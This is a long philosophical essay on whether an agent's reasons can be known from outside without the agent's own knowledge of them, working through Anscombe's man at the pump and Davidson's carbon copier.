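# Whether an agent's reasons can be understood from outside without the agent's own knowledge of them

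## What the question asks

People who ask why a neighbour sold her car usually want to know what she saw in selling it, and they usually find out by asking her. But an agent, meaning whoever or whatever acts, may be silent about its reasons, mistaken about them or unable to know them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an outsider can then still understand the agent's reasons, and about whether there are then any reasons to understand. Explaining action by reasons is a central topic in the philosophy of action, and the modern debate about it goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963).

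Suppose Ruth opens her sister's letter. When a friend asks why, Ruth says she did it to protect her sister, who has been ill. She explains that the envelope looked official and she wanted to be able to break any bad news gently. The friend, who saw her do it, thinks Ruth opened it out of curiosity. Ruth is not lying, but the friend may still be right. The claim that the friend understands Ruth's reason "without Ruth's own knowledge" of it can mean three things.

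"Without the agent's own knowledge" can mean that the friend makes no use of what Ruth knows. If Ruth had refused to talk, the friend would still have had the envelope, the look on Ruth's face and years of acquaintance to go on. The question is then whether an outsider can find out an agent's reason without asking the agent, who may well know it.

It can also mean that Ruth doesn't know her reason, and that the answer she sincerely gave is wrong. The question is then whether an outsider can know a reason that the agent does not. For that to happen, something Ruth didn't notice must have moved her to open the letter, and the friend must have better grounds for naming it than a lucky guess.

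The question also covers agents that could never give any account of why they acted, such as a sleepwalker or a mail-sorting machine that opens a letter. Here it is unclear whether an agent without self-knowledge can have a reason at all. If it cannot, an outsider who offers one has discovered nothing, however well the explanation fits.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A detective who works out a silent thief's reason from a pawn ticket does so without the thief's testimony, but the thief already knew the reason. If the friend is right about Ruth, an agent can sometimes have a reason without knowing it. But Ruth still knows why she does most things, so her case does not show that something with no knowledge of why it acts could have reasons.

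### Intentional action and its descriptions

The reasons in dispute are reasons for intentional actions, which Anscombe defined as the actions to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, separates that sense from two others. An answer to "Why?" can give evidence, as when someone says that they are serving french fries today because the sign said so. It can give a cause, as when the lights went out because a fuse blew. It can also give what someone was acting on, as when a man walks out of a lecture because he needs more coffee. Only this last use marks an action as intentional. Both a cause and a reason can be something that happened earlier. In a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, one person knocks a cup off a table after seeming to see a face at the window, and another kills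 a man who had killed his father. The face made the first person jump, while the second person acted on the fact that the man had killed his father.

An agent can reject the question by answering "I was not aware I was doing that". One event has many true descriptions, and the agent may know only some of them. In Anscombe's example, a man sawing a plank is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, in which case his sawing is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. On the view Anscombe and Davidson shared, alerting the burglar is still something the person does, because the same event is intentional under another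 description.

If Ruth had thought the letter was hers, she would have opened a letter intentionally but opened her sister's letter by mistake. A friend who asked why she opened her sister's letter would be looking for a reason that never existed. An outsider therefore has to find a description under which the act was intentional before looking for the reason. Anscombe also allowed that people sometimes act intentionally "for no particular reason", so an outsider who finds no reason cannot assume that one is hidden.

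### Reasons, motives and intentions

The word "reason" is ambiguous. In the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way sort reasons by the questions they answer. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. If a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, that fact is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce one. A motivating reason is the consideration for which the agent acted. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and that is her motivating reason even though it does nothing to justify the tax. An explanatory reason is any fact that helps explain why the action happened. In *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'* (2008), Alvarez describes Arthur, who shouts at a traffic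 warden because he is angry. His anger explains the shouting, but the fact that he was angry was not a consideration for which he shouted.

A motivating consideration can be false. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful, but she has not. Some philosophers say he acted for a reason that was false. Others, including Alvarez, say he had only an apparent reason. On either view, an outsider who knows the facts about Desdemona must still find out what Othello believed in order to understand him.

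"Motivating reason" is partly a term of art. Alvarez and Way use it only for the considerations to which an agent responds, and not for goals, desires or emotions. So neither Ruth's goal of protecting her sister nor the curiosity her friend suspects is a motivating reason in this sense. In these terms, Ruth holds that she acted because the letter might bring bad news, while her friend holds that she acted because the letter would tell her something her sister had kept from her. Ruth may well have believed both things and acted on only one, and Davidson used this possibility in an argument about what acting for a reason is.

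If the friend is right, curiosity was Ruth's motive, because it moved her to form her intention. Criminal lawyers have had to distinguish motives from intentions, and *The Unity of Motive* (Güver, 2024) illustrates the difference with the English case of *Inglis*. A young man lay in a coma after falling from an ambulance. His mother, distraught despite a hopeful prognosis, injected him with a fatal dose of heroin. Her intention was to kill him, and her motive was to end what she saw as his suffering. The court convicted her of murder because of her intention and treated her motive as irrelevant to her guilt.

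Legal writers use "motive" for either an emotion behind the intention, such as compassion or greed, or the further aim that the act serves. Güver argues that both uses refer to desire, since to kill out of compassion is to kill from a desire to end someone's suffering. Anscombe instead divided motives into three kinds: forward-looking motives, which are simply further intentions; backward-looking motives, such as revenge; and interpretative motives, such as friendship, which place the action in a certain light. She also denied that a motive is a cause, and saying that a motive "moved" someone doesn't settle whether she was right.

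Ruth and her friend may therefore be describing different things. "To protect my sister" states an aim, and "out of curiosity" names a motive. A person can have both at once. The two accounts conflict only if the friend thinks that protecting the sister played no part, or a much smaller part than Ruth believes.

### Knowing what one is doing and knowing why

Ruth could be wrong about her curiosity and still know exactly what she is doing with the envelope. Anscombe distinguished knowing why one is acting from knowing what one is doing. Someone who says "I was not aware I was doing that" refuses the question "Why?", and the action is not intentional under that description. Someone who says "I don't know why I did it" accepts the question but fails to answer it. Anscombe used the term "practical knowledge" for an agent's knowledge of what he or she is intentionally doing, which does not come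 from watching what happens.

It is less clear how far knowing what one is doing includes knowing why. Speaks reads Anscombe's criterion for intentional action as requiring that agents know both without observation. On this reading, self-deception is a counterexample, because self-deceived people act intentionally while holding false beliefs about why, and Speaks sees no way around it. If that is right, an agent can know what they are doing without knowing why.

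To act on a consideration, an agent must at least believe it, and some philosophers say the agent must know it. If Ruth opened the letter because it might bring bad news, she must in some way have had that thought. But believing that the letter might bring bad news is different from knowing that she acted on that belief, and her dispute with her friend is entirely about that knowledge.

Ordinarily Ruth's word would decide the matter. People can say what they are doing without looking, and nobody asks them for evidence of what they mean to achieve by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) sets out several explanations of this authority. The most familiar is that people know their own minds more securely than they know the world around them, and know them through introspection, which nobody else can do for them. Agentialists trace the authority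 to people's ability to make up their own minds. On their view, Ruth forms her intention in the light of reasons rather than discovering it by observation. On another view, which some attribute to Ludwig Wittgenstein, the authority is a social rule, and a listener who answers "I believe it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood how such talk works. Agents can still be wrong about themselves. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman called Kate believes her therapist when he wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. An occasional error of that sort does not remove an agent's authority. An agent would lose it over some range of actions if their account of those actions deserved no more trust than that of an observer who knew the same circumstances. Gilbert Ryle, writing in 1949, thought that this authority was never great, because the main advantage people have is that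 they are always present to observe their own behaviour.

An agent's authority over their own reasons can also seem to follow from the definition of a reason. Philosophers often describe a motivating reason as what the agent took to count in favour of acting. In *Knowing One's Own Motivating Reasons*, Eslami (2024) objects that this seems to make agents infallible about their own reasons, as if nothing could be someone's reason unless that person could report it. In Eslami's counterexample, a person rebukes a friend for a racist comment and believes that the comment was the reason, while others can see that the reason was who made it. By contrast, if pain after surgery had made the person touchy, the pain would be only an explanatory reason for the rebuke, and might excuse it.

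The worry about the definition is probably too strong. People can take something to count in favour of an action without knowing that they do, unless they are always aware of such attitudes, and few philosophers now think that people are aware of all their mental states. The usual definition therefore allows for reasons that the agent does not know about. Eslami's example is also weaker than it looks, because it stipulates that the onlookers are right. It shows that it makes sense to say onlookers know an agent's reasons better than the agent does, but leaves open how anyone could tell in a real case that they do.

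### What an outsider has to go on

Ruth's friend can watch whether Ruth steams the envelope open and reseals it, and whether she stops reading once the news is clearly harmless. The friend can ask Ruth, though an answer draws on whatever Ruth knows about herself. She can use background knowledge of the sister's illness, Ruth's habits and what official envelopes tend to contain. She can imagine being in Ruth's place, with a sick sister and a letter on the mat. If she had fewer scruples, she could also run an experiment, leaving out a letter that could not contain bad news to see whether Ruth opened it too.

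The ten cases below come from philosophy, history, psychology and computing. Each removes or weakens something Ruth's friend could normally rely on: the agent's testimony, the agent's awareness of the act, or the truth of the agent's own account. Three concern artificial systems, because explaining their decisions has become part of the same debate. The cases before them do not depend on whether a machine can be an agent.

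## Anscombe's man at the pump and the agent's knowledge of what he is doing

Ruth and her friend disagree about why Ruth opened the letter, but neither doubts that Ruth knew she was opening it. Anscombe thought an action could not be intentional unless the agent had this kind of knowledge, and in *Intention* she invented a case to examine it.

In a passage that the University of Notre Dame reprints, Anscombe describes a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. The party chiefs of a great state live there with their families, and the chiefs are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. Someone else has put a poison into the source that builds up in the body and has no noticeable effects until it is too late for a cure. This person has calculated that better men will take power if the household dies, and has told the man at the pump about the calculation and the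 poison. Anscombe adds that, as the man pumps, muscles contract in his arm, the arm's shadow on a rockery looks like a face from one position, and the pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. Anscombe then asks what the man is doing.

### The chain of descriptions

Anscombe asks the man "Why?" about one description of his action after another. *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* (Schwenkler, 2015) quotes his answers. He says he is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping. He is pumping because the house needs water and also, he adds under his breath, to finish off the people in it. Most of these answers give a further description of the same action.

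Anscombe picked out four such descriptions: moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. They come in order, because each after the first gives the man's intention in doing what the previous one describes. He moves his arm to operate the pump, and he operates the pump to replenish the water supply. He does all of this to poison the inhabitants, so "to poison them" would also answer the question why he is moving his arm. Anscombe held that the man performs one action under four descriptions, since moving his arm in these circumstances is poisoning the inhabitants. One can also ask why he is poisoning them. If he answers that the other lot will get in once these people are gone, he is stating a hope for the future and no longer describing what he is doing at the pump.

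The rhythm isn't part of this order. In Anscombe's dialogue, the man knows about the rhythm. The pump clicks anyway, and he has found out how to make it beat time, which he does for fun. He therefore makes the rhythm intentionally, but he isn't beating time in order to pump or pumping in order to beat time, and the poisoning would go ahead without the rhythm. The University of Notre Dame's commentary changes the example so that he hasn't noticed the rhythm and so doesn't make it intentionally. An observer who took the clicks for a signal to an accomplice would be wrong in both versions.

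### How the man could refuse the question

Suppose nobody had told the man about the poison. He would move in the same way and the household would still die. But because he did not know he was poisoning them, he could refuse the question why he was doing it, and neither the hope of a better government nor anything else could have been his reason for it. Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, so a person acts intentionally under a description only if he knows he is doing what it describes.

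The refusal doesn't prove that the man lacked the knowledge, since he may be lying. Sometimes the refusal is barely intelligible. If the man sawing Smith's plank says he didn't know he was sawing a plank at all, his listeners have to guess what he means. Anscombe suggested that he might not have known the word "plank".

An agent can also refuse the question by saying that he merely noticed what he was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* includes this among the replies that show an action was not intentional. Suppose the man glances at the rockery, sees the face and realises that his own arm is casting it. He then knows that he is casting the shadow, but he still isn't doing it on purpose, because he found out just as a passer-by might have. To act intentionally, then, an agent must know what he is doing in some special way, which Anscombe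 first described as knowing it "without observation".

### Knowing without observation

People can usually say whether their knee is bent without looking at it or working it out from a separate sensation in it. Anscombe took this sort of case from Wittgenstein, and *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* traces how she extended it from the position of the limbs to what a person intends. Knowledge without observation is too broad to pick out intentional action by itself. Someone who knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump knows without observation what made him jump, but he did not jump on purpose. Anscombe noted that people also know without observation of the muscular spasm that sometimes comes as they fall asleep, though they cannot say without observation what caused it.

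The idea can also seem to claim too much. *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge* (Li, 2026) gives the case of someone painting a wall yellow. The painter can presumably say without looking what he means to do, but it is hard to see how he could know without looking that the wall is turning yellow. Anscombe held that what he does is what happens on the wall, at least when things go well, and that his eyes only help him do it, just as a person can write with his eyes shut, though less neatly. She refused to say that he knows only his intention and his arm movements without observation and learns what happens to the wall by observing it. If what he really did were confined to his intention, she argued, it would be mere luck when the wall changed to match.

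Li objects that someone who writes with his eyes shut can still feel the pen and the paper, and asks whether he could write at all if every sense were cut off. Li's answer builds on a recent proposal by Adrian Haddock. Suppose a man notices that somebody is ringing a bell, realises that he is that person and concludes that he is ringing it. He knows what he is doing, but not in the way people ordinarily know what they are doing on purpose. Someone who rings a bell on purpose never has to work out who is ringing it, although he does know about the bell through his senses. Haddock treats this person's knowledge that he is ringing the bell and his perception of it as two sides of a single piece of knowledge, in which he perceives the bell as someone acting on it and not as a bystander. Li thinks Haddock leaves it unclear how the two sides fit together, and draws on Jean-Paul Sartre to explain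 it. According to Sartre, anyone conscious of an object is also conscious of being conscious of it, without any further act of reflection. Li concludes that observation is part of an agent's practical knowledge and not just an aid to it.

The example of writing shows only that people need some sensation to write. They need oxygen too, but oxygen is not part of their knowledge of what they are writing. The example of the painter supports Li better, because he could not know that the wall was turning yellow if he couldn't tell when his roller had run dry. If Li is right, the man at the pump and a person watching him have more in common than the phrase "without observation" suggests, since both rely on their senses to know that water is flowing. The difference between them would then be the part that the man's knowledge plays in the pumping.

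### "The cause of what it understands"

Anscombe explained that part with another example, in which a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might match word for word. If butter is on the shopping list and the man comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and he cannot correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. Anscombe called knowledge like the detective's "speculative", because it derives from the facts and has to agree with them. She described practical knowledge, in a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands".

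Aquinas asked how God could know the created world without learning about it from the world. He compared God to the maker of a house, who has the house in mind before it exists, while everyone else learns about it from the finished building. Anscombe's own example is a man who directs the construction of a building by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving any reports. If all goes well, he knows what the workers have built. She then asked how this could be knowledge if the workers failed to carry out the orders. Ozaltun, in a close reading of that section of *Intention*, argues that Anscombe meant knowledge of what actually happens, and that she did not avoid the problem by limiting the director's knowledge to what he has ordered.

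Anscombe's readers disagree about what "cause" means here. Richard Moran and several others take it in Aristotle's sense of a formal cause, which is whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Schwenkler explains the idea with a woman called Vashti, who is moving her hand to crack an egg, to make a soufflé, for her daughter's breakfast. Without Vashti's knowledge of what she is doing, the same movements could equally be part of making an omelette, or lunch, and nothing would make it true that she is cracking the egg because she is making a soufflé. Her knowledge joins the movements as means and ends. Anscombe compared actions to writing on a blackboard. Chalk marks are a sentence only because they have a meaning, so nobody could identify the sentence first and discover later that it meant something. She thought it equally impossible to identify a human action first and discover later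 that one could ask "Why?" about it.

Schwenkler accepts this but thinks it leaves something out. Wittgenstein imagined leaves that think "now I'll go this way" and "now I'll go that way" as the wind blows them about. Their thoughts might always match their movements, and they might think of one movement as a means to another, but they would still not be doing anything, because the wind would move them the same way whatever they thought. Schwenkler therefore adds that practical knowledge must help guide the action. If the shopper wants butter and realises he has picked up margarine, he will put it back, unless he changes his mind about what to buy. Someone who picks up a packet just to see what it is, by contrast, will correct only his belief about it. In *Practical Knowledge*, a later chapter on the closing sections of *Intention*, Schwenkler argues that Anscombe herself meant both kinds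 of cause, with the agent's knowledge making the action what it is and also helping to bring it about.

The causal reading gives an outsider more evidence of what an agent knows about his own action. If the agent's knowledge guides what he does, an observer should be able to see its effect whenever he corrects something that has gone wrong. If the knowledge only made certain descriptions true of his movements, he might have moved in exactly the same way without it, and watching him would not show whether he had it.

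Schwenkler's reading also allows agents to be wrong about what they are doing. In one of Anscombe's cases, the pipe has a hole round the corner that the man doesn't know about, so he would say, falsely, that he was replenishing the water supply. Schwenkler adds the case of a man who has picked the wrong pump and is filling the cistern of some other house. In both cases the man has a false belief about his own action, although the remedy is to mend the pipe or change pumps. Schwenkler also argues, against Anscombe, that people sometimes do what they intend without knowing that they are doing it. Davidson's example of a man making carbon copies is the most influential argument for that conclusion.

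### What someone watching can know

Anscombe held that observers can often say with fair certainty what a person intends, because a true description of what someone is doing often also describes what they mean to do. Anyone who watches the man at the pump can see that he is pumping, and would need some special reason to doubt that he means to.

*Intention, Action and States of Mind* describes a familiar legal doctrine on which an action consists of a bodily movement that others can see and a state of intention that they cannot, so a court must always infer a defendant's intention from outward evidence. On Anscombe's view, this is wrong about ordinary cases. People who watch the man see him pumping, without first seeing an arm go up and down and then inferring an intention behind it. They would not describe what they saw as pumping if they had no notion of people doing things on purpose.

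Other people can simply see what the man at the pump is doing, even though what he is doing depends on what he knows. He and an observer know the same fact, that he is pumping to fill the cistern, but he knows it by doing it and she knows it by watching him. Likewise, the shopper and the detective both know that the shopper is buying butter, and the detective can see that this is true even though only the shopper's knowledge helps to make it true. Anscombe's comparison with writing also helps, because someone can read a sentence on a blackboard without consulting the writer, even though the marks would not be a sentence if nobody had ever meant or understood anything by such marks.

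An outsider can therefore understand the man at the pump without asking him, but what she understands depends on his own knowledge. If he did not know about the poison, an observer who explained his pumping as an assassination would be explaining something he was not intentionally doing, however well her explanation fitted the deaths. For the same reason, on Anscombe's account, an agent cannot act for reasons without knowing what it is doing.

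How much the observer can learn from watching the man depends on the description of his action. She can see that he is pumping. To know that he is replenishing the supply of the house, she must know where the pipe leads. She could watch him all day without learning whether he is poisoning anyone on purpose, because he could move in exactly the same way whether or not he knew about the poison. She needs evidence of what he knows, but it doesn't have to come from him. She might have overheard the conversation in which he learned about the poison. She may even know more than he does about what is happening. If she can see the hole in the pipe and he cannot, she knows that he is trying to replenish the supply and failing.

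### The man who was only doing his job

Anscombe then changed the story to make the man's intention harder to establish. This time he knows that the water will poison the household, but when someone asks why he is poisoning them, he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. If he is telling the truth, he is not poisoning them intentionally. The poisoning is no part of why he pumps, and he would pump in the same way if the water were clean. His knowledge of the poisoning is speculative, like the knowledge he might have of his shadow.

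But a man who wants the household dead could give the same answer. If nothing but their answers distinguished the two men, an agent could settle what he was intentionally doing just by announcing it, aloud or to himself. Anscombe rejected that idea. In her essay "War and Murder", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, she mocked the devout bomber who makes the deaths of innocent people "accidental" by directing his intention elsewhere. She also denied that a killer is innocent of murder whenever the deaths are not his aim. In "Mr. Truman's Degree", her pamphlet against Oxford's decision to honour the president who had ordered the atomic bombings of Japan, she allowed that people who attack military targets carefully may kill civilians without murdering them, but not if they are unscrupulous in considering the possibilities.

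Anscombe proposed ways of testing the man's answer. Someone could tell him that the poison is old and won't work. If he was only doing his job, he should take the news calmly and go on pumping. If he is dismayed, or goes to look for fresh poison, then he wanted it to work. He may also reveal this without prompting. Suppose one of the inhabitants is about to notice something odd about the water, and the man calls her over to distract her. His job gives him no reason to do that, and the more such incidents there are, the harder it becomes to believe him. As Schwenkler points out, these tests assume that people who do something intentionally use their knowledge of what they are doing to keep it on course.

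The tests are fallible, as Anscombe admitted. The man might hide his dismay, or give up the plan when he hears that the poison is useless. The tests also reveal little when everything goes smoothly, because the poisoning then requires nothing of him beyond his job. But they show that what the man says is not the only evidence of what he is intentionally doing, and that other evidence can outweigh it.

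If the man fails these tests, he was most likely lying. In that case he knew all along that he was pumping in order to kill the household, and the outsider has discovered something the man already knew. Anscombe's theory has more difficulty with a man who sincerely believes that he is only doing his job but is dismayed by the news about the poison and keeps distracting the inhabitants. He behaves just as the liar does, so by her tests he is poisoning them intentionally, but by her requirement of practical knowledge he is not, unless he knows what he is doing in some way that he cannot admit even to himself. She could insist that such a man is impossible, but Freud's patients seemed to many people to be very like him.

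### Explanation as an exchange between two people

Anscombe's "Why?" is a question that one person puts to another. Roessler (2014), in *Reason Explanation and the Second-Person Perspective*, uses this feature of her account, which he calls "second-personal", to challenge a widely held view of how reasons explain actions. On that view, people make sense of an action by naming the agent's motivating reason, which leaves open whether there was any normative reason for the action. A historian could explain the corrupt minister's tax this way without judging whether she had good reason to introduce it.

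It is harder to stay neutral about whether a reason is a good one in a conversation. If the man at the pump says that he is poisoning these people because they are exterminating the Jews, he is stating a fact and presenting it as counting in favour of what he is doing. The person who asked can agree, deny that it is true, or deny that it would justify poisoning a household with children in it. In each case they are discussing both whether there is reason to do what he is doing and why he is doing it. Answers of the form "in order to" seem more neutral, but Roessler regards them as less basic because they are incomplete. "I'm pumping in order to poison them" leaves open why the fact that pumping will poison them should count in favour of pumping. If the exchange is the basic form of explanation, an outsider who says "his reason was that they were exterminating the Jews" is reporting the kind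 of answer the man could give if asked.

Jonathan Dancy's work suggests an objection. Others can explain an action well even when, like Othello's, it rests on a false belief. If someone drinks from a bottle that he wrongly thinks contains gin, Dancy would say that his reason was that, as he believed, the bottle contained gin. To explain the action is to show that there would have been most reason to do it if things had been as the agent believed. Suppose the person who claims to have poisoned the water was lying and the water is clean. Once the man at the pump learns of the lie, he can no longer say that he is pumping because the water is poisoned. An observer who knows of the lie can still explain why he was pumping, without thinking there was any reason to do it.

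Some philosophers, including Jennifer Hornsby and John McDowell, reply that mistaken actions make sense only in relation to successful ones. People can understand why a man drinks what he wrongly takes to be gin because they understand why someone would drink gin. This may well be true, and normative reasons would then have a place in every explanation of this kind. But it doesn't show that an explanation has to begin in a conversation. Even if children learn what reasons are by asking people and being asked, an adult who has learned this can explain the man's pumping without ever speaking to him.

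## Davidson's carbon copier and acting without knowing it

Davidson thought that Anscombe had asked too much of agents, and he illustrated this with a man who wants ten copies of what he is writing. The man has put carbon paper between the sheets, so that the pressure of his pen prints the words on each sheet below, more faintly every time. He presses hard and doubts that the words are reaching the bottom sheet, but they are. Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, quote Davidson's verdict in "Intending" (1978) that if the man is producing ten legible copies, he is "certainly doing it intentionally".

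Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, notes that the objection to Anscombe also needs an assumption about knowledge and belief. In full, the argument is:

1. The man is intentionally making ten legible copies.
2. He does not believe that he is making ten legible copies.
3. Nobody knows something without believing it.
4. The man therefore does not know that he is making ten legible copies.
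5. So people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it.

Suppose a colleague lifts a corner of the stack while the copier writes and sees the words appearing on the tenth sheet. She knows that he is making ten copies, and he does not. She therefore knows that he is succeeding, whereas the observer who could see the hole in the pipe at the pump knew only that the man was failing to do what he intended. If Davidson is right, an outsider can know what an agent is intentionally doing when the agent doesn't. The copier also wouldn't refuse Anscombe's question. If someone asked why he was making ten copies, he might say that he hadn't been sure he was, but that the committee has ten members.

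### What the copier knows

The man does know that he is writing, pressing hard and trying to make ten copies. Many philosophers have therefore weakened Anscombe's requirement. Özaltun lists versions that require agents to know only what they intend or what they are trying to do, or only to have some true beliefs about their action. Davidson could accept much of this. In "Agency" (1971), where he had already used the example, he allowed that the man knows he is trying. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, argues that Davidson required agents to have a belief about the particular action they are performing, and that his view was therefore much closer to Anscombe's than most readers suppose. The copier meets the weaker requirement, but that requirement omits Anscombe's claim that agents know what is actually happening.

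Michael Thompson and Will Small defend the stronger claim by pointing out that making copies takes time. Kirley (2022) explains their argument in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*. Someone who wants ten copies normally writes on the top sheet, checks the stack, takes out the good copies and writes again on what is left. People can be doing something they may never finish, just as someone can be driving to a friend's house while taking a wrong turn. So the man may know that he is making ten copies without knowing whether this attempt has reached the last sheet. If his colleague finds the tenth sheet blank, the man learns only that he has more to do.

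That describes ordinary copying well, but suppose the man has only one attempt, because a messenger is waiting at the door. Then he is making ten copies only if the words are reaching the tenth sheet, and he doesn't know whether they are. Thompson and Small concede this, but they deny that he is making the copies intentionally, since if he succeeds it will be by luck. Thompson compares him to someone buying a lottery ticket, and Small compares him to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile.

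### Luck and surprise

Some successes, such as winning a lottery, are too lucky to count as intentional. But Kirley argues that Thompson and Small have confused luck with surprise. In one of Kirley's examples, a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die and wins unless that number comes up. She will probably win and won't be surprised if she does, but she won't have won intentionally. A dancer with stage fright may expect to miss a difficult move that she has managed in practice. If she lands it, she will be surprised, but she will still have done it intentionally.

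The dancer knows how to do the move, but there is no such know-how for the player to have. She may not know that she knows how, which Kirley thinks is quite common. A pianist who is out of practice may wonder whether she can still play the *Moonlight Sonata*, then sit down and play it. Similarly, pressing hard is a sensible way to make ten copies, and the man with one attempt does it with the same skill he would use to make two or five. Kirley concludes that he may well be making the ten copies intentionally.

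This seems right if the man can usually press hard enough to mark ten sheets. If he could not do it again in twenty attempts, Small's runner is the better comparison. Davidson did not say which he had in mind, but he needed only one case in which the man has the skill but lacks the confidence.

Shepherd and Carter avoid the uncertainty by choosing agents whose skill is not in doubt. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols got a hit in about 36 per cent of his turns at bat, compared with a major-league average of about 26 per cent. Shepherd and Carter think it obvious that he got many of those hits intentionally. Suppose he believes, correctly, that he is getting a hit as he swings. In similar circumstances that belief would usually have been false, so it is not knowledge. Kirley doubts some of the sporting examples, because a batter has to guess what the pitcher will do, so his choice of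 swing depends partly on luck. That objection does not apply to a professional golfer putting from eight feet, who has no opponent trying to stop the ball and still makes the putt only slightly more than half the time.

### Knowledge without belief

Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, rejects the assumption that knowledge always involves belief. Someone who knows that the pangolin is endangered knows it by believing it. But on Campbell's account, someone on her way to the bar knows that she is going there because she intends to go, and her intention takes the place of belief. If she absent-mindedly walks home with her housemate instead, she will tell her friends that she meant to come, not that all the evidence suggested she was coming. The copier does intend to make ten copies, so if intention can take the place of belief, his doubts do not immediately show that he lacks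 knowledge.

But Campbell's own account of knowledge makes it hard to say that the copier has this knowledge. Campbell follows John Hyman in holding that to know a fact is to be able to use it as one's reason for doing or thinking something. Suppose the copier tells a typist to go home. If he doubts that the words are getting through, his reason can hardly be that he is making ten copies, but at most that he hopes he is. He might say "I'm making ten copies" to explain why he is pressing so hard, but he would say the same, and press just as hard, if the tenth sheet were blank. So his reason seems to be that he is trying to make ten copies. The Pujols example also poses a difficulty for this reply, because Pujols does believe that he is getting a hit. Lam (2023), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, similarly argues against Campbell that agents plainly do have beliefs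 about what they are doing on purpose, and that a second kind of knowledge does not explain how those beliefs amount to knowledge.

In *Practical Knowledge*, Schwenkler gives up the strict requirement and treats knowledge of one's action as the normal case. Shepherd and Carter report that, on his view, exceptions arise when something makes a person's abilities less reliable than usual. The person can still do the thing on purpose, but he doesn't know that he is doing it because he is too likely to fail. Schwenkler calls these circumstances "decidedly unusual".

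Shepherd and Carter find cases like the carbon copier's everywhere. A cook tries to crack an egg without letting any run down the side of the bowl, and a man tries to shave a rough patch of skin without drawing blood. Both often fail, but when they succeed, they do so intentionally. In each case, though, the agent is doing something easy in the hope of a difficult result, and the cook has no doubt that she is cracking an egg. Schwenkler is therefore right about easy descriptions of what people do, such as "cracking an egg", but people often act intentionally without knowing it under difficult ones, such as "cracking an egg without spilling any". Someone standing beside the bowl may see that the egg has gone in cleanly as soon as the cook does.

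### Acts that people can do only on purpose

A recent argument against Anscombe's requirement does not rely on difficult tasks. Anscombe also held that people can do certain things, such as greeting or hiring someone, only intentionally. In *Essentially Intentional Action*, Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis defend this claim with the example of trying. A person can poison the water by accident, but it is very odd to say that they accidentally tried to. A sleepwalker who pulls at his sister's locked door looks like a counterexample, since anyone watching would say that he was trying to open it. But the next morning he can truthfully tell her that he wasn't trying to open her door, because he was asleep. They conclude that "try" has two senses. In the weaker sense, the sleepwalker is trying because he pulls the handle in order to open the door. The stronger sense also requires that he do this intentionally.

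If Anscombe's requirement is correct, anyone who is trying in the stronger sense must know that they are trying. Juan Piñeros Glasscock (2020) argued that this cannot always be true. Suppose a man pushing at a stuck door gradually gives up. A thousandth of a second before he stops trying, he is still trying, but he cannot tell that instant from the one when he stops, so his belief that he is trying is too close to being false to count as knowledge. Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese save the requirement by denying that there is anything people can do only intentionally. On their view, the man might still be trying near the end, but no longer intentionally. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis reply that this gives up the more plausible of Anscombe's two claims to keep the less plausible one.

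If Piñeros Glasscock is right, people do not always even know that they are trying. But the man at the door lacks this knowledge only for an instant, and someone watching him could not pick out that instant either, whereas the copier does not know whether he is making the copies until somebody lifts the sheets.

### Reasons as causes

If the copier can make ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is doing so, something other than this knowledge must make his action intentional. Davidson looked for an answer in the action's causes. He had set out his causal theory in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers were convinced when the paper appeared that reasons could not cause anything. If Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude, they would have denied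 that his decision caused him to kneel. Largely because of Davidson, most philosophers of action now think that such a decision does cause the action.

On Davidson's theory, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. The attitude can be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. It need not involve judging the action worth doing, since a man might long all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it a good idea. Davidson called the attitude and the belief together a "primary reason", so he used "reason" more widely than philosophers who reserve it for the considerations on which people act. He held that the primary reason for an action is also its cause. The copier wants ten copies and thinks pressing hard might produce them, and this desire and belief cause him to press hard. Davidson's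 definition strictly requires him to believe that pressing hard will produce the copies, so it has to be loosened a little to fit a man who has doubts.

Davidson's chief argument was that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason. A man may want to lose weight and think that exercise will help, but exercise only because his friends do. His wish to lose weight would make the exercise reasonable whether or not he acted on it. If the wish was his reason, he exercised *because* of it, and Davidson saw no way to explain this "because" except as causal.

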